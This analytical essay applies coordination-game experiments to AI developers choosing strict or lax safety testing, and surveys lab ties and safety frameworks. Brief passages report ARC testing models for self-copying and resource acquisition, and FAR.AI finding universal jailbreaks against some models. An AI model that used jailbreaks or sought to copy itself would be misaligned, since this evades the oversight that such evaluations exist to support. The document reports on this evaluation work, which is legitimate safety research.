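The platform markets had only four players, which must have helped, but the payoffs also differ. A weakest-link player can earn a guaranteed $0.70 by choosing 1. In the platform game, neither choice is safe, because a player left alone on either platform earns 1. Players have to guess where the others will go, and the better platform is an obvious guess. They need to be only 43% sure that the other three will choose it together.

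Players can also leave the worse platform without everyone else's agreement. When all four use it, each earns 7. If one buyer and one seller move to the better platform together, they still earn 7 each, so they lose nothing by going first. In a weakest-link group of four, by contrast, two players who raise their effort earn less until the other two do the same.

Another set of experiments by Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil suggests that dependence on the lowest choice does more damage than group size alone. Groups of nine played a game in which payoffs depended on the middle choice, so one careless player could not drag everyone down. According to Crawford, these groups did not fall to the lowest choice. With few exceptions, they settled within ten rounds on the middle choice from the first round, so a good start could last.

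Developers choosing a common report format or shared test software are in much the same position as the platform users. Two companies can benefit from comparable results before the rest of the industry joins, but a format that only one company uses has little value. Choosing between rigorous and cheap testing is different, because cheap testing offers a company a nearly guaranteed return, while rigorous testing may earn it nothing if its rivals are lax. Developers could therefore agree quite easily on how to report their tests and still fail to agree on how demanding the tests should be.

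## Coordination experiments on networks

In the experiments described so far, players met in pairs or all belonged to one group. Other researchers have placed volunteers on networks, where each person plays only with their neighbours, who also have other neighbours. The models of ties assume that people choose their best response to their neighbours, and that the pattern of ties therefore affects the outcome. These experiments test both assumptions.

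### Circles, grids and closed groups

Berninghaus, Ehrhart and Keser (2000), in *Conventions and Local Interaction Structures*, had students in Karlsruhe play a stag hunt for 20 rounds. Against one partner, a student earned:

| | The partner is demanding | The partner is safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Demanding** | 90 | 10 |
| **Safe** | 60 | 80 |

The adoption threshold is 0.7, close to the 0.75 that two developers face when there is no penalty on laxness. A student with two partners therefore did better by being demanding only if both partners were demanding, and a student with four partners only if at least three were.

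Some students played in closed groups of three, each partnered with the other two. Others played with their nearest neighbours on a circle, or with their four neighbours on a four-by-four grid whose edges wrapped around. Each student made one choice per round, which applied to all their partners, and earned either the average or the lowest of the results. After each round, students learned how many of their partners had chosen each option. Those on circles and grids didn't know the size or shape of their network.

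| Network | Partners each | Result that counted | Demanding choices, round 1 | Demanding choices, all rounds | Groups that were ever all demanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed group of 3 | 2 | Lowest | 71% | 85% | 7 of 8 |
| Circle of 8 | 2 | Lowest | 53% | 25% | 1 of 8 |
| Closed group of 3 | 2 | Average | 75% | 88% | 8 of 8 |
| Circle of 8 | 2 | Average | 69% | 72% | 5 of 8 |
| Circle of 16 | 4 | Average | 53% | 66% | 4 of 8 |
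| Grid of 16 | 4 | Average | 49% | 39% | 1 of 8 |

Students chose the demanding option less often on circles than in closed groups, but the difference was statistically significant only when the lowest result counted. In all eight of those circles, there was a point when every student chose the safe option. Four circles ended that way, although the researchers write in their introduction that all eight did. Part of the gap may come from group size, since the circles had eight students and the closed groups only three. In a group of three, a student who keeps choosing the demanding option directly influences everyone else.

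The number of partners on a circle made no significant difference, although four should have been better than two if students always chose their best response. After a single lapse, only half of a neighbour's partners would still make the demanding choice on the two-partner circle, which is below the threshold, compared with three quarters on the four-partner circle.

The gap between the four-partner circle and the grid is harder to explain, because students on both read the same instructions and could not tell which network they were on. On the circle, a student shares at least one partner with each of their partners, while on the grid none of a student's partners play each other. Berninghaus and colleagues simulated both networks with the same decision rule, and the simulated players changed their choices 27% of the time on the circle and 50% of the time on the grid. The students changed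 less often, but also changed more on the grid than on the circle (14% against 11%). Students who had seen more changes among their partners were also more likely to choose the safe option. The grid may therefore have hurt coordination by making partners look unreliable.

### Tight groups of partners

Networks also differ in clustering, which is high when a player's partners are often each other's partners. Cassar (2007), in *Coordination and cooperation in local, random and small world networks*, compared rings, random networks and small-world networks. Players tended to reach the payoff-dominant equilibrium on all three, but made the payoff-dominant choice significantly more often on the small-world networks, where clustering is high.

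Antonioni, Cacault and colleagues (2013), in *Coordination on Networks*, doubt that the difference is real. They report that Cassar's networks each had 18 people, with four partners each on average, who played for about 80 rounds. Cassar did only ten runs across the three types of network, and in most of them a large majority made the demanding choice at the start and everyone made it by the end.

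Their own experiment used payoffs with the same structure as Cassar's. Two demanding players earned 5 each and two safe players earned 3 each. When the choices differed, the demanding player earned 1 and the safe player 4, so the threshold was two-thirds. In each of four sessions, 20 people played 30 rounds on each of four networks. Everyone had five partners. Two of the networks had random ties. The other two consisted of four groups of five, in which each person was tied to the other four members and one person outside the group. Players saw how many of their partners had made each choice, but not what those partners earned.

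In the researchers' simulations, players who always chose their best response did much worse on the random network than on the network of tight groups. When 85% started out demanding, about 31% fewer ended up demanding on the random network. With human players, the two kinds of network did not differ significantly. At least 80% of people were demanding in the first round, and nearly everyone soon was.

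In two of the eight networks made up of tight groups, at least one group ended up mostly making the demanding choice and another mostly the safe one. The two camps of three developers get stuck in the same kind of split, but most of the networks in the experiment avoided it.

Antonioni and colleagues also found that people became gradually more likely to make a demanding choice as more of their partners did, with hardly any jump at two-thirds, where the best response changes. When the researchers simulated players who behaved this way, the difference between the two networks also disappeared in the simulations.

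### Three theories of where groups settle

*Equilibrium selection in network coordination games* (Frey, Corten and Buskens, 2013) tested three competing theories of which outcome a group on a network will settle on when the better outcome requires the riskier choice.

One theory is that players see that one equilibrium is better for everybody, expect the others to see it too, and choose it from the start. If so, the shape of the network should make no difference.

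Another possibility is that people begin with a mixture of choices and adjust to what their neighbours have just done. The outcome would then depend on how many players are demanding at the start, and it could also depend on the network, which determines whose choices each player responds to.

The third theory concerns noise, meaning the occasional mistakes that underlie stochastic stability. It predicts that even a settled group will eventually shift to the risk-dominant equilibrium, and that the shift will happen soonest where everyone has only a few neighbours.

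According to Antonioni and colleagues, the networks had only six players, and in most runs everyone could see everyone else's choices and positions. Most groups reached the payoff-dominant equilibrium. Groups with experience of the game usually did so very quickly, which is consistent with deducing the answer. Players new to the game got there by adapting to each other. The network's shape did not affect how likely these new players were to reach that equilibrium.

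Experience probably helped partly because most groups coordinated well, so most returning players had already seen others make the demanding choice. People whose earlier groups had failed might have returned more cautious. Antonioni and colleagues add that network effects are hard to detect with only six players. A small effect could therefore have gone unnoticed, though an industry with six main developers would be the same size as these groups.

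The theory that noise favours the risk-dominant equilibrium holds only if people follow a neighbour who makes a mistake. If they keep to their own choice, the mistake does not spread. Frey and colleagues concluded from how their players reacted to deviations that noise does not necessarily favour that equilibrium.

The students in Karlsruhe were similarly patient. On the circle of eight where averages counted, students who had just chosen the demanding option and saw one of their two partners choose the safe one switched to it only 20% of the time. If one student switches and the two neighbours decide independently, there is about a 65% chance that neither follows. When the lowest result counted, 35% switched. These figures may overstate most people's patience, because students who were still choosing the demanding option late in a game were probably more determined than the others.

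Students also often stuck with the safe option. On the circle where averages counted, those who had just played safe and seen both partners choose the demanding option played safe again 49% of the time. If developers behave like this, an established strict standard could survive an occasional lapse, but an established lax standard could also survive a few companies adopting stricter ones.

### More ties and less certainty

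Charness, Feri and colleagues (2014), in *Experimental Games on Networks*, studied a game in which, unlike in those experiments, adding a partner in itself increased what a player could earn. An inactive player earned 50, and an active one earned 33.33 for each active partner. If all partners are equally likely to be active, a player with two partners earns more on average by being active when that likelihood is above 75%. The threshold is 50% with three partners and 37.5% with four. A player with one partner always earns more by being inactive.

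The full study had 580 participants in three sets of experiments. In some games, players earned more by doing the opposite of their partners. Each game lasted 40 rounds, and players moved to new positions on the network every round.

The first set used groups of five. In one network, three players were all connected to each other and could profit from being active together. When everyone knew this was the network, those three were active 74% of the time. The groups were drawn from four pools, three of which coordinated well, while the fourth drifted into inactivity.

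In another version, players knew how many ties they had but not which network they were in. They knew only that this network was 80% likely and that nobody could profit from being active in either of the two alternatives. Many players tried to coordinate at first, but by the last ten rounds only 4% of those with two ties and 15% of those with three were active. Raising the probability to 95% slowed the decline but did not stop it.

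*Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Games on Networks* (2012), an early working paper by the same team, reported that when there was more than one equilibrium, players started with the efficient one but eventually converged to the inefficient one. The researchers then ran more experiments, and the 2014 version reported more favourable results. In the new five-person networks, some players could always profit from being active together, whichever network they were in. Even when players knew only their number of ties and the odds of each network, those with two ties were active 73% to 79% of the time and those with three about 95%. Uncertainty about the network seems to have hurt coordination most when the network might have made it impossible.

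The last set used networks of 20 people. Players knew the network and how many ties they had, but not their exact position. On the sparsest network, those with two ties were active only 25% of the time, and activity declined over the game. After the researchers added seven ties, players with two ties were active about 90% of the time, and those with three or four nearly always. Clustering had no significant effect, though activity was already so high that an effect would have been hard to detect.

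The added ties clearly helped in this game, but they also raised what an active player could earn. In the first table, a developer's payoff is the average of its results with each rival, so another tie doesn't make strictness more profitable in this way. The experiment supports connecting developers more closely only if each new tie brings its own benefit, such as a shared testing tool that improves with every user.

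### Why the results differ

The thresholds in these experiments were similar, so they can't explain much of the disagreement. The size of the reward relative to the risk varied much more. The table compares the two. The reward is what each player gains if everyone chooses the demanding action instead of the safe one, and the risk is what a player loses by choosing the demanding action when everyone else chooses the safe one.

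| Payoffs | Threshold | Gain if all are demanding | Loss from being demanding alone | Gain divided by loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berninghaus and colleagues | 0.70 | 10 | 70 | 0.14 |
| Charness and colleagues, players with two ties | 0.75 | 16.67 | 50 | 0.33 |
| Two developers, first table | 0.75 | 6 | 12 | 0.50 |
| Antonioni and colleagues; Cassar | 0.67 | 2 | 2 | 1.00 |

Antonioni and colleagues' players risked 2 to gain 2, and at least 80% made the demanding choice in the first round. The students in Karlsruhe risked 70 to gain 10, and on the circles and grids only about half to two-thirds made the demanding choice at first. A group that starts above the threshold can improve if its members just respond to each other, while one that starts below it needs some members to be patient. Antonioni and colleagues also describe an experiment by Boun My, Willinger and Ziegelmeyer, in which the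 most common choice in the first round strongly influenced the final outcome. People on a circle of eight settled on the risk-dominant choice more often than people who could meet anyone, but the circles still often reached the better outcome. Zhang and Bolton (2012) likewise explain the outcomes of their network experiment by how risky it was to try to coordinate.

Experience can strengthen either outcome. It helped Frey and colleagues' players, and Berninghaus and colleagues report that in an earlier experiment, groups with more rounds ahead of them were more likely to reach the payoff-dominant equilibrium. But when Charness and colleagues' players were unsure which network they were in, experience led them to stop trying. The students in Karlsruhe played only 20 rounds, and many of their larger networks had not settled by the end, so more time might have changed some of those results.

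The experiments also differed in what players could see. In most of Frey and colleagues' runs, players could watch the whole network, while the students on circles saw only totals for their own partners. A player who can see that a lapse is isolated has less reason to react to it. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Antonioni and colleagues' players also saw only totals and still coordinated well.

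The experiments therefore provide little evidence that the shape of a fixed network usually decides the outcome. The clearest exception is the grid, where students did worse than on a circle with the same payoffs and instructions. A map of the ties between AI developers would probably be less informative than knowing how many of them are already strict, how much they would gain from a common standard, and how much one would lose by being strict alone. All these games also had one outcome that was better for everyone, unlike the games 240 people played in *An experimental study of network effects on coordination in asymmetric games* (Broere, Buskens and colleagues, 2019).

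### When players can drop a partner

Arno Riedl, Ingrid Rohde and Martin Strobel had groups of six play a stag hunt. In some groups, everyone had to play with all five others, while in other groups players could choose their partners. Groups whose players could choose played more efficiently. Players who took the demanding action excluded those who took the safe one, and the excluded players switched to the demanding action in response.

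The payoffs in the first table show why this can work. Suppose three of six developers are strict and three are lax. Each developer's total payoff is the sum of the payoffs from its ties, and a missing tie adds zero.

| | All ties in place | Strict developers have cut their ties to lax ones |
|---|---|---|
| A strict developer stays strict | 36 | 36 |
| A strict developer turns lax | 64 | 36 |
| A lax developer stays lax | 66 | 24 |
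| A lax developer turns strict | 54 | 54 |

With all ties in place, every developer does better by being lax. Strict developers lose nothing by cutting their ties to lax ones, because being strict against a lax rival earns them 0. Once those ties are cut, a lax developer can more than double its payoff by turning strict, provided the strict developers restore their ties to it. A strict developer no longer gains by turning lax, because the other two would cut their ties to it.

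Exclusion has worked less well in games about cooperation. Riedl, Rohde and Strobel note that most earlier experiments that let players change partners found only a small improvement, which often didn't last. One reason may be that in a prisoner's dilemma, unlike a stag hunt, a player who has been let back in can still gain by cheating.

In 2008, Dean Corbae and John Duffy studied choice of partners in groups of four. The players first chose their ties and then played several rounds of a stag hunt with the resulting neighbours. Theoretical models of partner choice mostly favour the risk-dominant equilibrium, but players chose the payoff-dominant one more often, both in this experiment and in one that Corten and Buskens published in 2010. Corbae and Duffy paid each player the average result across all neighbours, so a player gains immediately by dropping a partner who plays safe. With the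 developers' payoffs, a strict developer with two strict and three lax partners averages 7.2, and would average 18 if it cut its ties to the lax ones.

AI developers can't cut their competitive ties, so suppose that all six keep competing and that strict ones form partnerships only with each other. A strict developer would gain 28 from turning lax, as in the column with all ties in place, but would lose two partnerships. Each partnership would have to be worth more than 14 to keep the developer strict. Competing against a strict rival is worth only 18, so exclusion from partnerships could keep a group strict only if those partnerships were worth nearly as much to the developers as their own business.

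## Staff, partnership and funding ties between developers

The large American AI developers have many ties to one another. Many of their researchers have worked for a competitor, and some of the biggest companies rent computing power to their rivals and own shares in them. If such ties spread evaluation practices, these companies have had plenty of opportunity to adopt each other's.

### Who has worked for whom

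Dario Amodei, Jack Clark and several other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Amanda Askell, who had co-written OpenAI's paper on cooperation, joined them. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling very capable models, moved to Anthropic in 2024. xAI recruited heavily from Google. In *Elon Musk's xAI Runs on Ex-Google Talent*, Wayt used LinkedIn and X profiles to identify at least 40 former Google employees whom xAI had hired since 2023.

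Two firms have counted larger movements of staff. Zeki Data, a British data company, used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering roles at ten companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports Zeki's finding that, of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse. Between DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favour, partly because DeepMind had a larger, longer-serving staff.

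Many of the staff who move between AI developers go to Anthropic. In 2025, Anthropic hired 22 people in the roles Zeki tracks for every one it lost, compared with 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta. Anthropic can learn a lot from its recruits about how rivals test their models, but those rivals get fewer people who can describe Anthropic's testing. This imbalance matters in a stag hunt, where cooperating pays off only if others cooperate too, because both sides need assurance about what the other is doing.

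These figures cover researchers and engineers in general, so they don't show how many evaluation specialists moved. Zeki also leaves out managers and executives, so it would not count a head of safety who changed employers. The best-known moves of summer 2026 had little to do with evaluation. Noam Shazeer, who co-led Google's Gemini models, went to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for predicting protein structures, went to Anthropic.

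Fortune (2025) reported noncompete agreements at DeepMind that stop people from joining a competitor for 6 to 12 months, which delays any knowledge they bring. DeepMind has also reportedly imposed a six-month embargo on some sensitive papers. When a company publishes less, its rivals have more to learn from its former staff, but some of what those people know may be out of date after a year's wait.

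### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wanted the ability to slow the automation of AI research if necessary, but did not ask for a pause, The Decoder reports. They argued that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to help build the tools for such a slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

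akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list of signatories that day:

| Employer | Signatories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% |
| Google | 191 | 17% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% |
| All others | 18 | 2% |

The letter had 1,324 signatories when Willison (2026) wrote about it in early August. Almost all those who signed on the first day worked for four companies, though Communicate's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates* notes that employees of Microsoft, Mistral and Thinking Machines also signed.

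Signatories with a direct say in testing include OpenAI's head of safety, Google's vice-president for AI safety and alignment, and the engineer who leads Meta's platform for safety evaluations. Amodei signed as Anthropic's chief executive. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reproduces a company statement from OpenAI supporting the idea.

Staff at each company can learn from a letter like this what their counterparts elsewhere think. Google and OpenAI employees gave this as the purpose of an earlier letter about military uses of AI. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, they accused the US government of trying to divide the companies and wrote that the strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand". In Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit's experiment, a recommendation worked better when players knew that everyone had heard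 it, and a public list of names has a similar advantage.

But signing doesn't commit employers to anything, the signatories disagree among themselves, and their subject was the pace of research rather than evaluation. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) says that slowing down alone would put any company at too great a disadvantage, even though staff across the industry agree. If it is a prisoner's dilemma, knowing that a rival's employees are sincere doesn't change a company's best choice.

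### Cloud contracts

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) obtained internal documents about three partnerships: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with Anthropic. All three cloud companies also develop AI models, so they compete with the developers they supply. The FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) describes what the cloud companies get in return.

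The partnerships gave cloud companies access to model specifications, development methods, and testing and deployment processes. At least one partnership let employees of one company work inside the other. One of the companies called these employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on information about technology. If evaluation practices spread through partnerships, these employees are a likely channel.

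Some partnership terms also affect when a model comes out. In at least one partnership, the developer could not release a new model itself before launching it on its partner's cloud. Under such a term, a two-week delay for testing would also delay the partner's product. This is one of the payoff ties described earlier, and it could make a cloud company impatient with strict evaluations.

The FTC withheld many details to protect trade secrets, so outsiders often can't tell which partnership a term belongs to. Its documents date from September 2024 or earlier. "Testing" may mean ordinary checks of speed and quality, and the FTC gives no example of a cloud company copying a partner's test for dangerous capabilities.

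### Shareholdings

By January 2025, Microsoft, Amazon and Google had committed about $24 billion to OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft disclosed $13 billion of funding commitments to OpenAI in a quarterly filing, and press reports described a further $750 million. Amazon announced its $8 billion investment in Anthropic. Press reports put Google's investment in Anthropic at $2.55 billion, of which $2 billion was a maximum. Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic reportedly carry no voting rights.

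According to aicentral's *The "Safety" Cartel*, Microsoft owns roughly 27% of OpenAI. Microsoft gave the same figure in October 2025, but OpenAI has sold more shares since, so the stake is probably smaller now. If Microsoft counted 27% of OpenAI's profit as its own, its adoption threshold towards OpenAI would fall from 0.75 to about 0.56. OpenAI's threshold would stay at 0.75 because it has no matching stake in Microsoft.

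Several investors now back both OpenAI and Anthropic. In November 2025, Microsoft announced that it would invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia up to $10 billion. In February 2026, OpenAI announced up to $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion from Nvidia. An investor in both would gain if both were strict, according to the payoffs in the first table. But Nvidia also sells chips to both developers and would lose sales if they slowed down. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has called recent warnings about AI "irresponsible" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026).

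The main ties look like this. A dash doesn't rule out smaller ones.

| Pair | Staff | Partnership | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI; engineers mostly move to Anthropic (SignalFire) | Each tested the other's models in 2025 | Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia back both |
| Google DeepMind and Anthropic | 25% of recent DeepMind leavers (Zeki Data) | Google supplies cloud services | Google had invested up to $2.55 billion by January 2025 |
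| Google DeepMind and Meta | 21% of recent DeepMind leavers (Zeki Data) | — | — |
| Google DeepMind and OpenAI | 14% of recent DeepMind leavers (Zeki Data) | — | — |
| Google and xAI | At least 40 former Google staff (Wayt) | — | — |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | One person sat on both boards for over three years (FTC) | Cloud services, chip design, rights to OpenAI's technology | Roughly 27% in October 2025 |
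| Amazon and Anthropic | — | Cloud services, chip design | $8 billion by January 2025 |
| Microsoft and Anthropic | — | Microsoft supplies cloud services | Up to $5 billion, announced in 2025 |
| Amazon and OpenAI | — | Amazon supplies cloud services | Up to $50 billion, announced in 2026 |
| Chinese and American developers | Mostly separate recruitment | — | — |

### How capability thresholds spread

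Capability thresholds are a good test of whether ties between developers spread evaluation practices, because the early steps are public. In early 2023, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, tested whether early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude could copy themselves and acquire resources. ARC's evaluation team, which later became the independent organisation METR, also developed the idea of a responsible scaling policy, in which a developer names in advance the capabilities that would require stronger protections and stops if it can't provide them.

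Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023 and credited ARC's team with originating the framework. OpenAI published its own version that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024.

Anthropic's acknowledgement makes the shared outside evaluator the best explanation for the first step. Staff ties may have helped, since Anthropic's founders and ARC's founder, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI. OpenAI's adoption is harder to explain because any of three influences could have been enough: it had also worked with ARC, it could read Anthropic's policy, and the British government had asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before a summit in November 2023.

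Other practices did not spread, even between companies with strong ties. Anthropic had no cyber threshold when it released Mythos Preview, although OpenAI had one and Anthropic had hired from OpenAI for years. The Future of Life Institute's review showed that other developers did not quickly adopt Anthropic's use of a controlled trial on biological weapons either. This may be partly because few people were leaving Anthropic for its rivals, but the expense of such trials would also explain it.

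xAI's choice of benchmarks has a more personal link. Dan Hendrycks became an adviser to xAI in 2023 while directing the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. He also co-wrote the papers that introduced WMDP, MASK and the Virology Capabilities Test, all of which xAI has used or proposed to use. He may well have influenced the choice. But the papers are public, and developers he did not advise have used some of the same tests.

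### What shared directors passed on

Research on other industries also suggests that ties between companies spread some practices but not others. In *Corporate Elite Networks and Governance Changes in the 1980s* (1997), Gerald Davis and Henrich Greve studied how large American companies responded to a wave of hostile takeovers. Many adopted "poison pills", which make a takeover very expensive by letting existing shareholders buy new shares cheaply. Many also adopted "golden parachutes", which are generous payments to executives who lose their jobs after a takeover.

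Davis and Greve found that poison pills spread quickly between companies that shared directors, while golden parachutes spread slowly and mainly among companies in the same area. The same directors could have spread both practices, so shared directors alone don't determine what spreads. Davis and Greve link the difference partly to how legitimate each practice seemed. Among AI developers, a test that helps a company defend its release decisions might therefore spread more easily than a threshold that could stop a launch.

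Practices can also change as they spread between organizations. In *How Golden Parachutes Unfolded*, Fiss, Kennedy and Davis (2012) examined golden parachute contracts and found that companies modified them when adopting them. Two AI developers might likewise both adopt "capability thresholds" but set them at very different levels.

A shared director ties two AI developers more closely than most other links do, because the director votes on both boards at once. An engineer usually leaves one company before joining the other and may have little say in either. The closest example is Reid Hoffman, who sat on the boards of Microsoft and OpenAI at the same time until 2023. US competition law restricts direct competitors from sharing directors, so such ties are unlikely to become common.

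### Why similarity doesn't prove influence

Companies with ties may resemble each other for reasons unrelated to those ties. Suppose developers with cautious leaders adopt a certain test 90% of the time, other developers adopt it 10% of the time, and each decides independently. Two developers of the same type will then make the same choice 82% of the time, and two of different types 18% of the time. If staff move only between companies of the same type, companies with staff ties will make the same choice far more often than companies without them.

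This worry is realistic because someone who cares about rigorous testing will look for a company that already does it. Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, signed the July letter and resigned in September, warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". He might have learned that view at either company or held it before he joined them.

Developers also face the same laws, read the same system cards and sometimes work with the same outside evaluators. After a serious incident, several might tighten their testing in the same month without consulting each other. Similar practice can also lead to a tie, if a company prefers partners whose testing it already trusts.

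The case for influence would be persuasive if a developer began using an unpublished test soon after hiring the person who had designed it elsewhere, while rivals without such a hire did not. Comparing every pair of developers is less useful. Six developers make 15 pairs, but each developer appears in five, so one unusual company can distort a third of the data. Davis and Greve, by contrast, had data on hundreds of companies and knew when each had adopted a practice.

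### Developers with few ties

Chinese developers are the most separate from the rest. DeepSeek and Moonshot have built models that compete with those of the American leaders, but they do not recruit from the same talent pool, according to Fortune (2026). DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund, rather than an American cloud company. The separation isn't complete, since xAI has hired from ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. But a standard that spread only through staff and investors would probably reach Chinese developers late, if at all.

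Smaller Western developers can also be outside the main group, even if their founders came from it. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, did research at Google before founding the company. In September 2026 he accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He objected to who writes the rules.

Developers with few ties to the others are a useful comparison when judging whether ties lead to shared standards. If DeepSeek adopted the same thresholds as Anthropic, shared staff could hardly be the reason, and published policies or regulation would be more likely. If only companies that had hired from Anthropic adopted them, staff ties would be a much better explanation, although those companies might have hired from Anthropic because they already wanted stricter testing.

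## How alike the developers' evaluations are

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all published policies in which they name the dangers they test for and promise to respond to bad results. The policies change often, so the table gives the date of each.

| Policy | Risks covered | Thresholds | When tests run | Outside testing | What a bad result triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
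| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | "High" and "Critical", defined by what the model makes possible | Before each major release, and earlier if OpenAI expects severe risk during development | If OpenAI thinks it is needed and feasible | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development, and a halt until OpenAI has specified them |
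| Anthropic, April 2026 | Biological and chemical weapons, automated AI research, sabotage by the model | Separate levels for known and novel weapons, among others | Before release, with periodic risk reports | Outside reviews of some risk assessments | Stronger safeguards, but no general duty to pause |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research, misaligned models | "Critical capability levels", with earlier alert levels | Regularly, to give early warning | If extra expertise is needed | A response plan and a safety review before release |
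| Meta, February 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks | Whether the model would help carry out a listed attack scenario | During development and before release | Outside experts where appropriate | High: no release until the risk is lower. Critical: development stops |
| xAI, 2025 | Malicious use, loss of control | Maximum rates of answering restricted questions and of dishonesty | Before release | No fixed requirement | The model doesn't meet the criterion for release |

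Some of the similarity is deliberate. OpenAI acknowledges in footnotes to its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that its capability and safeguards reports parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework influenced its criteria for choosing which risks to track. The developers still disagree about what to cover. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its framework in April 2025, and Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own five months later.

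A written threshold can also leave a lot undecided. OpenAI was still working out what its highest threshold, Critical, required when a model reached it. Its framework calls for a halt to development if a model reaches Critical before the company has specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that its Astra model had reached that level in cybersecurity. It paused the Astra work that did not meet its stricter security rules and promised to have government agencies and independent groups test the model before release, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the company was also rewriting the framework. In September, OpenAI classified Astra as Critical and began a limited release two days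 later.

### Similar thresholds, different tests

OpenAI and Anthropic have used nearly the same threshold for biological weapons. In OpenAI's framework, a model is rated High if it gives people with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. Anthropic was concerned about the same sort of people when it put Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3.

The tests behind the two thresholds are less alike. OpenAI's framework describes questions written by specialists on five stages of making a weapon, and tests of whether the model can use relevant tools. Anthropic's trial compared plans written with and without the model. OpenAI measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic's control group had basic internet resources in 2025. The same model could therefore be a large improvement over OpenAI's baseline but a small one over Anthropic's.

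OpenAI also sets scores in advance that indicate when a model may have crossed a threshold, but an internal group weighs all the evidence before making its recommendation. Two developers could therefore get the same score on the same test and still classify their models differently. The essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes the framework for containing almost nothing about the tests themselves, which leaves readers to look for them in system cards.

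Published grades for the developers mostly don't measure how similar their tests are. For the Future of Life Institute's safety index of July 2025, a panel of experts graded seven companies using dozens of indicators in six areas. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, and xAI and Meta a D each. The grades also cover governance and information sharing, among other things, so two companies could get the same grade with very different tests. The Institute also surveyed companies about their outside testers. In its *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI names the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs, while another respondent declines to name any.

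Stanford's transparency index scores companies one indicator at a time. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives OpenAI a zero on the indicator for disclosing how it acquired its training data, although OpenAI had listed the general kinds of source it used. The scoring is demanding about disclosure, but like STREAM's reporting criteria, it doesn't grade the tests themselves.

Running the same test on every developer's models is more informative. In July 2026, FAR.AI, a research non-profit, attacked the safeguards of four leading models under identical conditions (*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap*, 2026). It looked for universal jailbreaks, which it defined as attacks that succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area of risk. It found hundreds for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The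 cost of finding one differed more than a hundredfold between the model with the weakest safeguards and the two with the strongest.

xAI's own figure for Grok 4.5 under attack (0.73% compliance) is compatible with FAR.AI's result, because the two used different attacks and counted different things. But someone who saw only xAI's figure would have thought the safeguards much stronger than they were against FAR.AI's attacks. The developers have converged on publishing frameworks, and partly on how they word their thresholds, but much less on their tests or on how well a model must do to pass.

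### Strictness that depends on rivals

OpenAI's framework allows the company to lower its own requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the competitor has done, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause.

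A clause like this can make it safer to start out strict. In the first payoff table, a developer loses 12 by being strict against a lax rival. Suppose that it can relax its requirements once it sees the rival's choice, so that it loses only an amount c before it adjusts. It gains 4 by being strict if the rival is strict too, so its adoption threshold becomes

q* = c / (4 + c).

Without the clause, the loss c is 12 and the threshold is 0.75. If the clause reduces the loss to 3, the threshold falls to 3/7, or about 0.43. The clause also gives the rival a reason to be strict, because a lax rival can no longer count on getting the full 14 for long. This resembles the earlier strategy of being strict until the other side lapses, which turned repeated releases into a stag hunt.

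In a larger industry, the same clause can make strictness more fragile, since OpenAI may adjust if just one other developer is lax. With eight developers, for example, each might find strictness worthwhile if at least 75% of its rivals are strict. Six strict rivals out of seven would be enough, but a developer that used its clause whenever any rival lapsed would still become lax. If each of the seven rivals had an independent 95% chance of staying strict, all seven would stay strict only about 70% of the time. OpenAI's conditions reduce this danger because they require it to remain more protective than the company that lapsed.

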